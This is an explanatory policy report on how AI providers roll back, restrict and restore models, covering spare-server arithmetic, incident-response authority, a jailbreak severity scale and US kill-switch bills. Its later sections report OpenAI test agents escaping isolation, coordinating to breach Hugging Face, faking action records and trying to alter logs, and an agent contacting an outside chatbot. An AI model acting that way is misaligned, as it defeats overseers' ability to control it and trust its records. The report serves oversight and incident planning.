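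A provider can roll back quickly only if it has kept the old model's weights close to the machines that will run them. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, and Anthropic spreads each of its models across tens of chips or more. Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and a server (here, a group of chips holding one copy of the model) can read 2 gigabytes a second. Loading the weights takes a little over 8 minutes. If 100 servers load at once from shared storage that delivers only 50 gigabytes a second in total, each gets half a gigabyte a second and takes about 33 minutes. Keeping a copy of the weights on each server's own disks would avoid this bottleneck.

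The servers must also have the right type of chip. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, each of which needs its own optimisations. Idle servers with one type of chip are little use if engineers have prepared the old model only for another.

The instructions and tools around the model have to match it too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that each model behaves slightly differently, so the company adjusts its coding tool before each release. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, and on April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to keep its answers short. One later test showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it. A provider that rolled back the model but kept the new instructions could carry the fault over to the older model. It should save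 each model with the instructions and tool settings that staff tested with it.

Safety classifiers are an exception, because an old classifier may lack protection against attacks discovered since. Joyner and colleagues warn that any rollback can bring back known security flaws, and they describe setting a minimum version below which software can't go, which a provider could also do for its classifiers. However, a probe that reads the new model's activations may not work on the old one. In that case, the provider would have to keep updating the old model's checks for as long as it might need to bring that model back.

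### When there are too few spare servers

Suppose a provider withdraws its newest model from everyone. The previous model would need 500 servers to handle the displaced traffic, but only 300 spare servers have it loaded. The provider can load the previous model onto another 200, probably ones that were running the withdrawn model, or limit requests to 60% of normal.

In practice, the provider would limit requests while it loads the earlier model onto extra servers. For example, if users send 50,000 requests a minute and the provider has to refuse 20,000 of them at first, it needs 200 more servers that can each handle 100 requests a minute. If loading takes 15 minutes and the storage system can send the model to 20 servers at a time, the provider needs ten rounds, or 150 minutes. The number of requests refused each minute falls by 2,000 after each round. Over the 150 minutes, the provider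 refuses 1.65 million of 7.5 million requests, or 22%.

With 400 spare servers instead of 300, the provider would need only five rounds and would refuse 450,000 requests. Keeping the extra 100 servers idle is expensive, but they could do research work that the provider can interrupt.

A targeted restriction needs fewer spare servers. If the provider withdrew the model from users who account for 30% of its traffic, the old model would need only 150 of the 300 spare servers. A provider with little spare capacity therefore has a practical reason to restrict access narrowly.

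These figures assume that nobody resends refused requests, but many programs retry automatically. If every refused request came back once within a minute, the provider would initially receive 70,000 requests a minute instead of 50,000. ilert attributes one US region's slow recovery in Google's June 2025 outage partly to these retries. The provider should therefore include a waiting time in each refusal and vary it slightly between customers so that they don't all return together.

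Anthropic's status records don't show whether the June 2026 suspension overloaded its older models. IsDown's copy of the log lists errors on Opus 4.8 that began 73 minutes after the suspension notice. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records another 42 minutes of errors late on June 16, Pacific time. Neither source gives a cause, and Opus 4.8 had similar errors the day before Fable 5's release.

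### People and programs that depend on one version

Many customers pin their software to an exact model version so that its behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly. If the provider withdraws that version, the software may stop working. On June 15, 2026, three days into the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic separately retired Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. According to Claude Marketplaces (2026), requests that named either model would get an error, with no automatic fallback.

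Automatically replacing a model keeps the software running but can introduce faults that are harder to notice than an error. For example, an insurer's program might expect a model to label each claim "approve" or "review". If the fallback model writes "approve, subject to review", the program may pay a claim that needed review.

Companies that pass on requests to Claude have handled suspensions by rerouting requests to another model or by returning an error. In June, the content-management company Cosmic moved its customers' agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and reported no downtime in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*. LLM Gateway suspended Fable 5 over a usage-policy matter with Anthropic. It returned an error if a request named the model and skipped the model when choosing one automatically. Rerouting suits an agent that drafts web pages for a person to check, but an error may be safer for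 a hospital that has tested only one model for summarising patients' records, so it is best for each customer to choose in advance.

People can also become attached to a model's manner. OpenAI found after the GPT-4o rollback that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Someone who has confided in a model for months may feel its replacement as a loss, even if the new model performs better on every test. The people who most want a sycophantic model back may include those it was harming. Users' attachment is not a good reason to keep a harmful version running, but the provider should tell them plainly what is changing and let them keep their conversations.

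### What customers can prepare

Forrester's *Total Recall* advises companies to list every process that names a particular model and to test a fallback before they need it. The list should include purchased software, whose suppliers may also depend on one model. Forrester thinks few large companies had integrated Fable 5 deeply before its suspension, so suspending a model that had been available for a year would probably cause more disruption.

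To test a fallback, a company can run past work through both models and compare the results. If an insurer handles 20,000 claims a day and its program can't read the fallback's output for 30 of 1,000 past claims, it should expect about 600 failures a day after switching. It can fix the program in advance or arrange for staff to handle those claims. It should repeat the test whenever either model changes.

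The fallback should ideally come from another provider, since one order or outage can remove several models from the same provider. Forrester warns that choosing a foreign provider exposes the customer to another government's controls. The customer could also run a published model on its own machines, though that model may be less capable.

Contracts can require notice before a planned retirement but can't guarantee it in an emergency, because the law may forbid the provider from giving notice. A useful clause would require the provider to give notice where the law allows it, and otherwise to explain the withdrawal as soon as possible afterwards. It could also state whether the provider will reroute requests or return errors, and give the customer time to retrieve its data.

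### Bringing a withdrawn model back

Before restoring a model, the provider needs to decide what would make its return acceptable. The answer depends on why it withdrew the model.

| Reason for withdrawal | Condition for return | First users | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty behaviour | A new test detects the fault in the old version and finds none in the corrected one | Staff, then about 1% of users | The same test on live answers, and complaints |
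| Misuse | Independent testers can't repeat the attack or close variations of it | Vetted customers | New attempts, and accounts that seem linked |
| Legal order | Written permission | The users it covers | Any conditions attached to it |

When a provider restores access after misuse, a week without incidents among vetted customers shows that the service works but doesn't test the new safeguards, because those customers have little reason to attack it. The provider still needs hired testers to try to get past the safeguards. When Fable 5 returned in stages, Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to report possible jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

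Restoring access to a small group first can also miss rare faults. Suppose a restored model would normally handle 10 million requests a day, and the provider starts with 1% of them. After one day, it has found no dangerous answers in 100,000 requests. A standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of requests, or 3 in 100,000. At full traffic, that could still mean 300 dangerous answers a day. The provider might accept 300 excessively flattering answers, but not 300 sets of working instructions for a biological weapon, so evidence about the most serious harms has to come from testing before anyone regains access.

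A returning model also needs enough servers. Anthropic initially let some subscribers use Fable 5 for only half their weekly allowance. On July 7, six days after the model's return, Anthropic's *Elevated errors for some models* (2026) reported errors that mainly affected Fable 5 but did not attribute them to demand. Tech2 later reported that Anthropic had found demand hard to predict and was adding the model to subscription plans in stages while it secured more computing capacity.

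Finally, the provider should publish a record of the incident. A commentator quoted by LeadDev wants such records to state what changed, when, who was affected and how the provider will prevent a repeat. OpenAI had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance and admitted that its release notes lacked detail, so a customer whose results changed that weekend would have struggled to find out why. The record should also give the exact versions of the model, instructions and classifiers, so customers can rerun their own tests. The provider should separately tell customers whose work it moved to another model. Cosmic left its customers' agents on Opus 4.8 until someone switched them back, and a customer who missed the announcement might still be using the fallback months later.

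## Who decides to restrict a model, and on what evidence

Most of the controls described so far take effect only after someone decides to use them. In June 2026 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to decide whether to take Fable 5 down, and the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. A provider can save time in an emergency by deciding in advance who may restrict a model and how strong the evidence must be.

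### From preparation to recovery

O'Brien and colleagues adapted their four-stage process from a US government guide to handling computer security incidents.

| Stage | Who acts | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Security, engineering, legal and business staff, with outside experts | Likely threats, thresholds for acting, a written response plan, fallbacks agreed with customers |
| Monitoring and analysis | Automated systems and the analysts on duty | Alerts sorted into real incidents and false alarms |
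| Execution | Whoever the plan authorises, with engineers | A restriction, working fallbacks, warnings to governments and other developers |
| Recovery and follow-up | Engineers, outside testers, senior managers | A decision on whether the model returns, a review of the causes, remedies for customers |

They want one team to own the whole process and suggest a security operations centre, a group that typically watches for attacks around the clock. During preparation, the company links each threat to a threshold and an action. In one of their examples, the threat is that a model makes biological weapons easier to design. The threshold is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes similar skill to design. If that threshold is met, the company calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for safety-critical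 customers and moves everyone else to the previous model.

During monitoring, an analyst has to work out whether each alert is a real incident, a mistake or an approved activity, such as a hired tester attacking the model. Serious cases go to the centre's director and then to the chief information security officer. If most alerts are false, staff start to assume that the next one is too. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering answers, and a high one for a shutdown.

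In the execution stage, containment comes before repair. Closing the account of someone designing a pathogen takes moments, but changing the model so it no longer helps with such designs may take weeks. If the user has already circulated the design, containment has failed, though wider restrictions can still stop others from doing the same.

One invented scenario is about who may act at night. Between 1am and 2am, a model starts giving unrelated answers to about 15% of requests, and over the next hour the share rises to 30%. When customers mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential users. By 5am the team on duty has concluded that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive and the security chief are asleep, so the team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down. In fact, the model itself caused the problem by taking computing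 power from other users' requests.

The automatic limit in this scenario is slower than it looks. People see only a tenth of the faulty answers, because programs read the rest. If the 3% complaint threshold is a share of all answers, the limit takes effect only once 30% of answers are faulty, even if everyone who sees a bad answer reports it. It would take effect much sooner if complaints were measured as a share of the answers people read.

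O'Brien and colleagues describe some precedents for dividing authority but don't recommend a particular division. Any worker on Toyota's production line could pull a cord to pause it, and Amazon lets customer service staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. In COVID-19 vaccine trials, either the company or an independent safety board could order a pause when a participant fell ill, but restarting required an investigation and a review by regulators. An AI company could copy this by letting many people impose a narrow, temporary restriction and requiring senior approval to lift it or to shut a model down completely. The team leader in the scenario would need an exception to the approval requirement for nights when nobody senior answers.

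### Rating how serious a finding is

On June 30, 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale for jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, such as weaker models.
- **Breadth** is the number of different attacks the same technique makes possible.
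- **Ease of weaponisation** is high if one prompt works almost at once and low if a skilled person needs many attempts.
- **Discoverability** is high if the technique is already public and low if finding it takes specialist knowledge.

The proposal contains no numbers. The table below applies a 0-to-3 scale, added here for illustration, to two invented findings.

| Criterion | Mild finding | Severe finding |
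|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker public models find the same bug | 3: no other public model can write these attacks |
| Breadth | 0: works on one outdated photo program | 3: works on hospital, bank and router software |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1: a skilled tester needed 40 attempts | 3: works on the first try |
| Discoverability | 0: the tester reported it privately | 3: someone posted it on a public forum |
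| Total | 1 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

For the mild finding, no user needs to lose access. The provider can add the prompt to its tests and deal with it in the next planned classifier update. A rushed classifier would probably refuse more harmless programmers than attackers.

For the severe finding, the provider should immediately move everyone except vetted security staff to a fallback model. The posted prompt already gets past the classifier, so lowering its threshold may not help, and attackers will soon reword the prompt. The fallback helps here because weaker models can't write these attacks, though they could do the tasks in Amazon's report. Other users can return to the original model once a new classifier blocks the prompt and its variations.

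Adding up the scores can mislead. A jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain and 3 for everything else totals 9 out of 12, yet it gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. A finding that scores 0 for capability gain should therefore never justify withdrawing a model, whatever its total. The provider also has to rescore findings as circumstances change. Discoverability can go from 0 to 3 within a minute if someone posts the prompt online, and capability gain falls when a rival releases a better model.

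The four criteria don't directly measure how much damage an attack would do or whether one is under way, although Anthropic's example of the most severe class includes a devastating attack in progress on power grids or banks. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a guide for other organisations, recommends weighting severity by who is affected and in what setting, so that wrong medical advice, for example, counts as more serious than a wrong answer to a trivia question. A provider needs this broader approach for faults that involve no jailbreak, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

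Who scores a jailbreak also matters. In June, Anthropic and the administration disagreed mainly about capability gain, and Anthropic's evidence came from its own tests. The scale would have defined what to measure but would not have settled the dispute, because a company with a product to sell and a government with undisclosed evidence could still have scored the same jailbreak differently.

### What companies have committed to

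OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework describes the company's internal plan for AI safety incidents. Staff, users, regulators, journalists or automated monitoring may report a problem, and the plan sets out how to judge its severity and which teams to notify. Response teams then investigate the problem and, if necessary, contain it.

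The table compares OpenAI's published commitments with Anthropic's June 30 post and Microsoft's guide. The guide is advice to others, so it doesn't commit Microsoft to anything for its own models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can restrict a released model | Unnamed "response teams" | Not specified | Assign an owner for each stage in advance |
| Round-the-clock staff | Security incident response | A team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports | Not specified |
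| Acting before full proof | Research jobs only: pause if staff can't rule out a real problem in 30 minutes | Worst jailbreaks only: start first measures once staff confirm the severity | Contain the harm within an hour, before finding the cause |
| Drills | None described | None described | At least one AI exercise a year |

Microsoft's guide is the most specific about timing. In the first hour, staff block inputs known to cause harm, switch on filters or restrict access. Over the first 24 hours they extend these measures to related cases, and over the following days or weeks they repair the classifier or model. After each stage they keep watching for a set period, because a model that behaves well in one test may fail the next. The yearly exercise should include a new type of harm, an unclear cause or a large number of harmful answers. One exercise a year is not much, since staff who joined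 after the last one would have had no practice.

OpenAI's senior decision-makers are easier to identify than the people who would act in an emergency. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The committee can also halt releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's governance. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had delayed some releases. Delaying a release is easier than withdrawing a model because nobody depends on an unreleased model.

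In these documents, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says who could withdraw a released model at night, what the time limit for doing so is, or how often alerts prove false. Companies have some reason to keep exact thresholds secret, since attackers could use them to avoid detection, but publishing a job title or the date of the last drill would help attackers very little.

### Acting before the proof is complete

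In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Casar (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote in a letter of September 2 that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but OpenAI had not stopped the tests either time. About 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, and some 700 had taken part in the attack.

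OpenAI changed its rules in August. According to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach* (2026), classifiers now check the model's internal activity at every step and pass worrying activity to more powerful automated investigators. If these find that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary, the system calls in safety, security and research staff. Under the 30-minute rule, staff who want a job to continue must show that the alert is false. Previously, jobs tended to continue when there was doubt.

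OpenAI also answered questions from Casar and a colleague, Doris Matsui, saying that it was building automated shutdown capabilities. It had earlier described its goal as fully autonomous shutdown when its models misbehave severely. These plans concern OpenAI's control over its own agents, not the withdrawal of a model from customers. Casar dates OpenAI's reply to August 31, while The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) gives September 2, the date of Casar's follow-up.

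Casar called the reply insufficient. OpenAI had not released the logs or said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission. It had neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests.

A case on September 20 tested the new rules. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected within 15 minutes that an agent in training had sent questions to an outside chatbot. A person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the alert was in the most serious class, staff missed the 30-minute limit by about two hours.

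A rough calculation shows when acting on an unproven alert makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *H* the harm per hour that a restriction would prevent, and *C* the restriction's cost per hour to everyone it affects. Acting is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

Suppose an attack would cost its victims $2 million an hour. Disabling one tool costs the provider and its users $50,000 an hour, so it is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 2.5% chance of being real. Withdrawing the whole model costs $1 million an hour, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%. The provider can therefore disable the tool at the first credible alert and spend the next half hour deciding whether to do more.

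OpenAI's 30-minute rule could also work for narrow restrictions on customers. Suppose a service gets 40 serious alerts a month, all false, and staff fail to resolve 10% of them within 30 minutes. The rule would then cause four unnecessary restrictions a month. Customers might tolerate losing a browsing tool for an hour four times a month, but they would probably leave a provider that withdrew its whole model that often.

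Companies have acted on incomplete evidence when doing so had little effect on customers. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities and paused some internal development, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls*. In June, by contrast, Anthropic kept Fable 5 running until the legal order arrived, though it also had technical reasons to doubt the evidence.

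### Why a company may hesitate

The calculation above includes everyone's costs, but a company may consider only its own. Suppose disabling the tool would cost the provider $25,000 an hour in lost sales and refunds, and the provider expects to pay 1% of the victims' losses, or $20,000 an hour. It would then lose money by disabling the tool, even if it were certain that the attack was real.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that withdrawing a model can break products, drive away customers, damage the company's reputation, and cause legal trouble if its contracts don't allow for withdrawal. False alarms also discourage withdrawal, because a manager who orders a needless shutdown causes a visible loss, and waiting usually turns out to be right.

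A company that withdraws a model loses more and achieves less if its rivals keep theirs online. If it withdraws the model because of a flaw that all leading models share, attackers may use another one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI describes its own pause in training and testing as a competitive disadvantage and argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also let it adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

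There are several proposed remedies, and each has a weakness:

- **Contract terms.** O'Brien and colleagues suggest clauses that allow emergency restrictions and exclude them from guarantees of uptime, so that a company isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model. But these clauses shift the loss to customers, and a company that pays nothing for a withdrawal has less reason to keep it narrow.
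- **Refunds.** Credits for lost service may keep customers loyal, but they make each restriction more expensive for the company. Fixing the amounts in advance at least lets managers know the cost before they decide.
- **Shared insurance.** Shipping companies pool large losses in mutual insurance clubs, and AI companies could do the same for forced withdrawals. The club would need rules to stop careless members from living off careful ones. It could also run out of money if one flaw affected every member's model at once.
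- **Joint rules.** In OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company calls for collective action by leading developers together with government measures that change their incentives. If all of them had to restrict a model on the same evidence, none would lose customers to a less cautious member. The rules would not bind a company that stayed out, and its model might be the one that attackers moved to.

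Committees and outside checks can counter commercial pressure inside a company. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organisations independently evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Assessors can find a weak alert system before it fails, but someone at the company still has to order a restriction.

Analysts and engineers also have to feel safe reporting a problem. In October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), an article about the company's fired safety researchers. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, staff who fear for their jobs are less likely to call for an emergency restriction.

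The pressure may also grow again once public attention fades. Monitoring adds about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine but said that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

### Keeping the evidence

A restriction can destroy the evidence needed to judge whether it was right. Restarting a server clears its memory, and closing an account may schedule its records for deletion. The provider should therefore copy the relevant requests and answers automatically when an alert comes in. It should also save the classifier scores, the exact versions of the model and rules, and a record of who decided what and when. If copying would take more than a few seconds during an attack, the provider should contain the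 attack first.

Microsoft warns that detailed logs conflict with systems designed to protect privacy by storing little, and advises organisations to resolve the conflict before an incident. The July attack shows why it matters how long logs are kept. According to Casar, the agents first got past OpenAI's internet boundary on May 26, 40 days before the company began treating the problem as a security incident. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, the limit Google Cloud sets for stored Fable prompts, it would have lost its records of the first breach. A provider can reduce the harm to privacy by keeping ordinary records briefly, preserving only those linked to an incident and limiting who can read them.

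Investigators also found that the agents had faked records of their actions and tried to alter the logs. Logs should therefore go to a separate system that the model can't write to. Outsiders may need access as well. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the July attack, but Casar complained that they had only six days of supervised access and could not study events before June 26. Since September, OpenAI has had a voluntary process for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can propose a case, and if staff disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

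### Notice to users and appeals

O'Brien and colleagues recommend telling customers in order of urgency. A company that runs a mental health app on the model should hear first, with an explanation of its fallback options. Other businesses come next, while an email and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers. The provider therefore needs a current list of safety-critical customers and a contact at each who answers at night.

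The notice should state what has stopped working, when it stopped, what will replace it and when the next update will come. It should separate what the provider knows from what it suspects, because the first explanation is often wrong. The provider can withhold the notice from suspected attackers, because security teams sometimes leave intruders alone for a while to learn who they are and how they got in, and a notice would warn them. The provider should delay acting against an intruder only if it can prevent serious harm in the meantime.

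Some people will lose access by mistake, so they need a way to appeal. Suppose a provider removes code execution from 20,000 accounts during an attack, and 1,500 users appeal. Ten reviewers who each handle 30 cases a day would need five days to review them all. Meanwhile, users should keep the ordinary chat model and be able to download their work. Reviewers should first handle appeals from hospitals and others with urgent needs. Whoever ordered the restriction shouldn't review the appeals, since people are slow to find fault with their own decisions.

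Appeals also help the provider check the rule itself. If 80 of the first 100 succeed, the rule is probably faulty, and the provider should correct it without waiting for the remaining appeals. Attackers will appeal too, with plausible stories that an AI model can write, so reviewers should rely on evidence that is hard to fake, such as confirmation from an employer or a long history of ordinary use.

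The provider can tell a user which rule they broke without revealing the signals that would help an attacker avoid detection. "Our system linked your account to automated attacks" gives an innocent user a more specific claim to dispute than "you violated our policies." If a government ordered the restriction, the provider can correct a mistake about whom the order covers, but it can't exempt anyone the order does cover. That user would have to challenge the order itself, and the provider should tell them which agency issued it if the law allows.

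## What current laws and bills require

Before officials can get a model restricted, they have to be told of a problem, the law has to let them order a restriction, and the company has to be able to carry it out. Lawmakers can address these separately, with a duty to report incidents, a power to order restrictions and a duty to be able to carry them out. In June 2026 the US government relied on its export control rules to order a restriction, but no law had required Anthropic to be able to carry out the order as written.

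The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not passed, would create all three. The two U.S. state laws in the table below contain only the reporting duty. The table is current as of early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Must the company be able to restrict? | Can officials order it? | Incident reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Yes | Yes, after an incident | Within 15 days | In a House committee |
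| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Yes | No, companies decide | None described | A senator blocked a fast vote |
| SB 1047 (California) | Full shutdown only | Only through a court | Within 72 hours | The governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | No | No | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No | No | Within 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |
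| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Implied | Yes | First report within 2 to 15 days | In force, but the code is voluntary |
| Rules on generative AI (China) | Implied | Yes | Yes | In force |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It would put the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in charge, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

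The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system, offer it to others online and earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test may leave out new models. If "such technology" means one particular model, Fable 5 would not have qualified in June 2026, because it had earned nothing in 2025. If it means all of a company's models above the cost threshold, Fable 5 would probably have qualified because of revenue from Anthropic's earlier Claude models. DHS could settle this, since the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year.

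A company can also fall under the bill by running a product built on someone else's model. If a cloud company earned $500 million a year from reselling Claude, it would need to be able to cut users off itself, without waiting for Anthropic. A start-up with a Claude-based app would probably earn too little to be covered. A developer that only publishes its weights may also fall outside the bill, because it doesn't offer the model through a programming interface or hosted service.

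The bill names four abilities that DHS must require and a longer list of measures that DHS must only "consider" requiring.

| Restriction by | Abilities DHS must require | Measures DHS must consider |
|---|---|---|
| User | Suspend an account or user | Slow down users' access |
| Capability | Suspend a "use pattern" | Disable or restrict a capability |
| Region | None named | None named |
| Endpoint | None named | None named |
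| Everyone | Stop the model from producing answers; end user access; shut it down | Slow, suspend or shut down the system; move dependent work to a backup or earlier version |

The bill doesn't define "use pattern". The term might mean a series of attempts to break into one bank after another, whichever accounts send the requests. DHS could perhaps stretch it to cover "all requests from country A", but a company could reply that this describes where people are, not how they use the model. It's also unclear whether the bill would have required Anthropic to sort its users by nationality. Even with every ability the bill requires, the company might still have had to shut down both models for everyone in June.

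The longer list is titled "graduated deployment-corrections framework", and both the term and the measures are similar to those of O'Brien and colleagues (2023). *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the press release for the bill, says that the bill would "establish" a graduated response framework. The bill's text is weaker, because DHS could consider the framework, reject it and write a rule that contains only the four required abilities. A company could then comply without being able to switch off an individual tool, such as web browsing, unless DHS counted use of that tool as a pattern.

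DHS would have to issue the binding rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law but would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Companies might therefore have to build the switch up to three months before they could read the standards.

### How an order would work

DHS would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. It could then issue an order, proportionate to the incident, directing the company to use any of the four required abilities. The company would have to preserve the weights and technical records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. DHS would then check compliance, for example by inspecting the company's premises, and report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report.

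If DHS orders a shutdown, the company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. DHS then has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request is treated as refused. A company that uses all 48 hours could therefore wait until a week after the order for an outcome.

The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC to review the order. The bill doesn't make it wait for DHS's answer, so it would probably go to court the same afternoon and ask the judges to suspend the order. The bill gives these rights only to the company, so Legion, the customer that sued over the June suspension, could not have used them. The bill also doesn't set an expiration date for orders.

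A company could owe up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. Ignoring an order for 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 suspension, could therefore cost up to $380 million. Before imposing a penalty, DHS would have to hold a hearing and consider factors such as the company's good faith.

One clause in the bill could substantially weaken these penalties. It treats a violation as if it had never happened when a "technical defect" caused it and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a fault found in a test, but a company whose switch failed during a real attack could also repair it three weeks later and owe nothing. Companies would therefore have less reason to rehearse their restrictions than the size of the fines suggests.

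### Whether the June jailbreak would have counted

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Fable 5 suspension and the Hugging Face attack. Whether it does depends on the definition of a covered incident, which has four parts:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
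- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count.

The June order followed Amazon's report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Nobody had told the model to shut down, the finding had caused no deaths, and there is no public sign that the model hid anything, so loss of control is the only category in the bill that might apply. The bill's examples include a system "altering operational rules or safety restrictions" without permission, but here people got around the restrictions and the model did what they asked. DHS could argue that helping with an attack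 is a goal Anthropic never intended, but Anthropic could reply that the researchers were carrying out a structured test.

On the public evidence, the June report was probably not a covered incident, so DHS could not have ordered anything under the bill. The stated worry in June was that foreign intelligence services would use the models, and the definition covers misuse by people only if it leads to one of the four results.

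It is less clear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and used a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties. DHS could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, so the exception stopped applying when the agents got out. OpenAI could answer that the exception also includes "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. A court would have to decide, probably long after the emergency.

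The definition also means that DHS can issue an order only after an incident has happened. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the text uses "credible risk" only for the measures DHS must consider requiring. Suppose thieves turned a model against several banks and had caused $60 million in damage by Tuesday, with another $80 million likely by Friday. DHS could not issue an order until the total reached $100 million, unless one of the other three parts of the definition applied.

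The bill would add a second route to a shutdown while leaving in place the existing export control powers, which its sponsors criticize as "awkward." A government that could not show a covered incident could still send the kind of letter it sent in June, with fewer procedural limits than the bill would impose.

### Progress in Congress

By late November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the bill lapses in early January and someone has to introduce it again. Its prospects might be better in the new Congress, because Democrats will control the House and, according to Broadband Breakfast, elected Lieu to their fourth-highest House post on November 18.

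John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, has proposed a narrower bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the seller would decide when to use it. Kennedy asked the Senate on September 16 to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which lets a single senator stop it. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that the requirement was too open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul offered a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay.

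Paul's worry applies less to Lieu's bill, because a program that checks prescriptions would rarely meet the bill's cost and revenue thresholds. But if a hospital's program ran on a large model, the hospital would still lose it in a shutdown. The bill requires DHS to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rule. It doesn't repeat this requirement for individual orders, though they must be proportionate.

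The day before Kennedy's attempt, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that members of both parties expected no AI legislation to advance, even though the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for the industry to slow down. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, said Congress never acts until it has a "holy heck moment".

A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect the state laws described below. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting and some other areas. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, said in a summary published on November 19 that states could keep laws more protective than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no new bill text had followed. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

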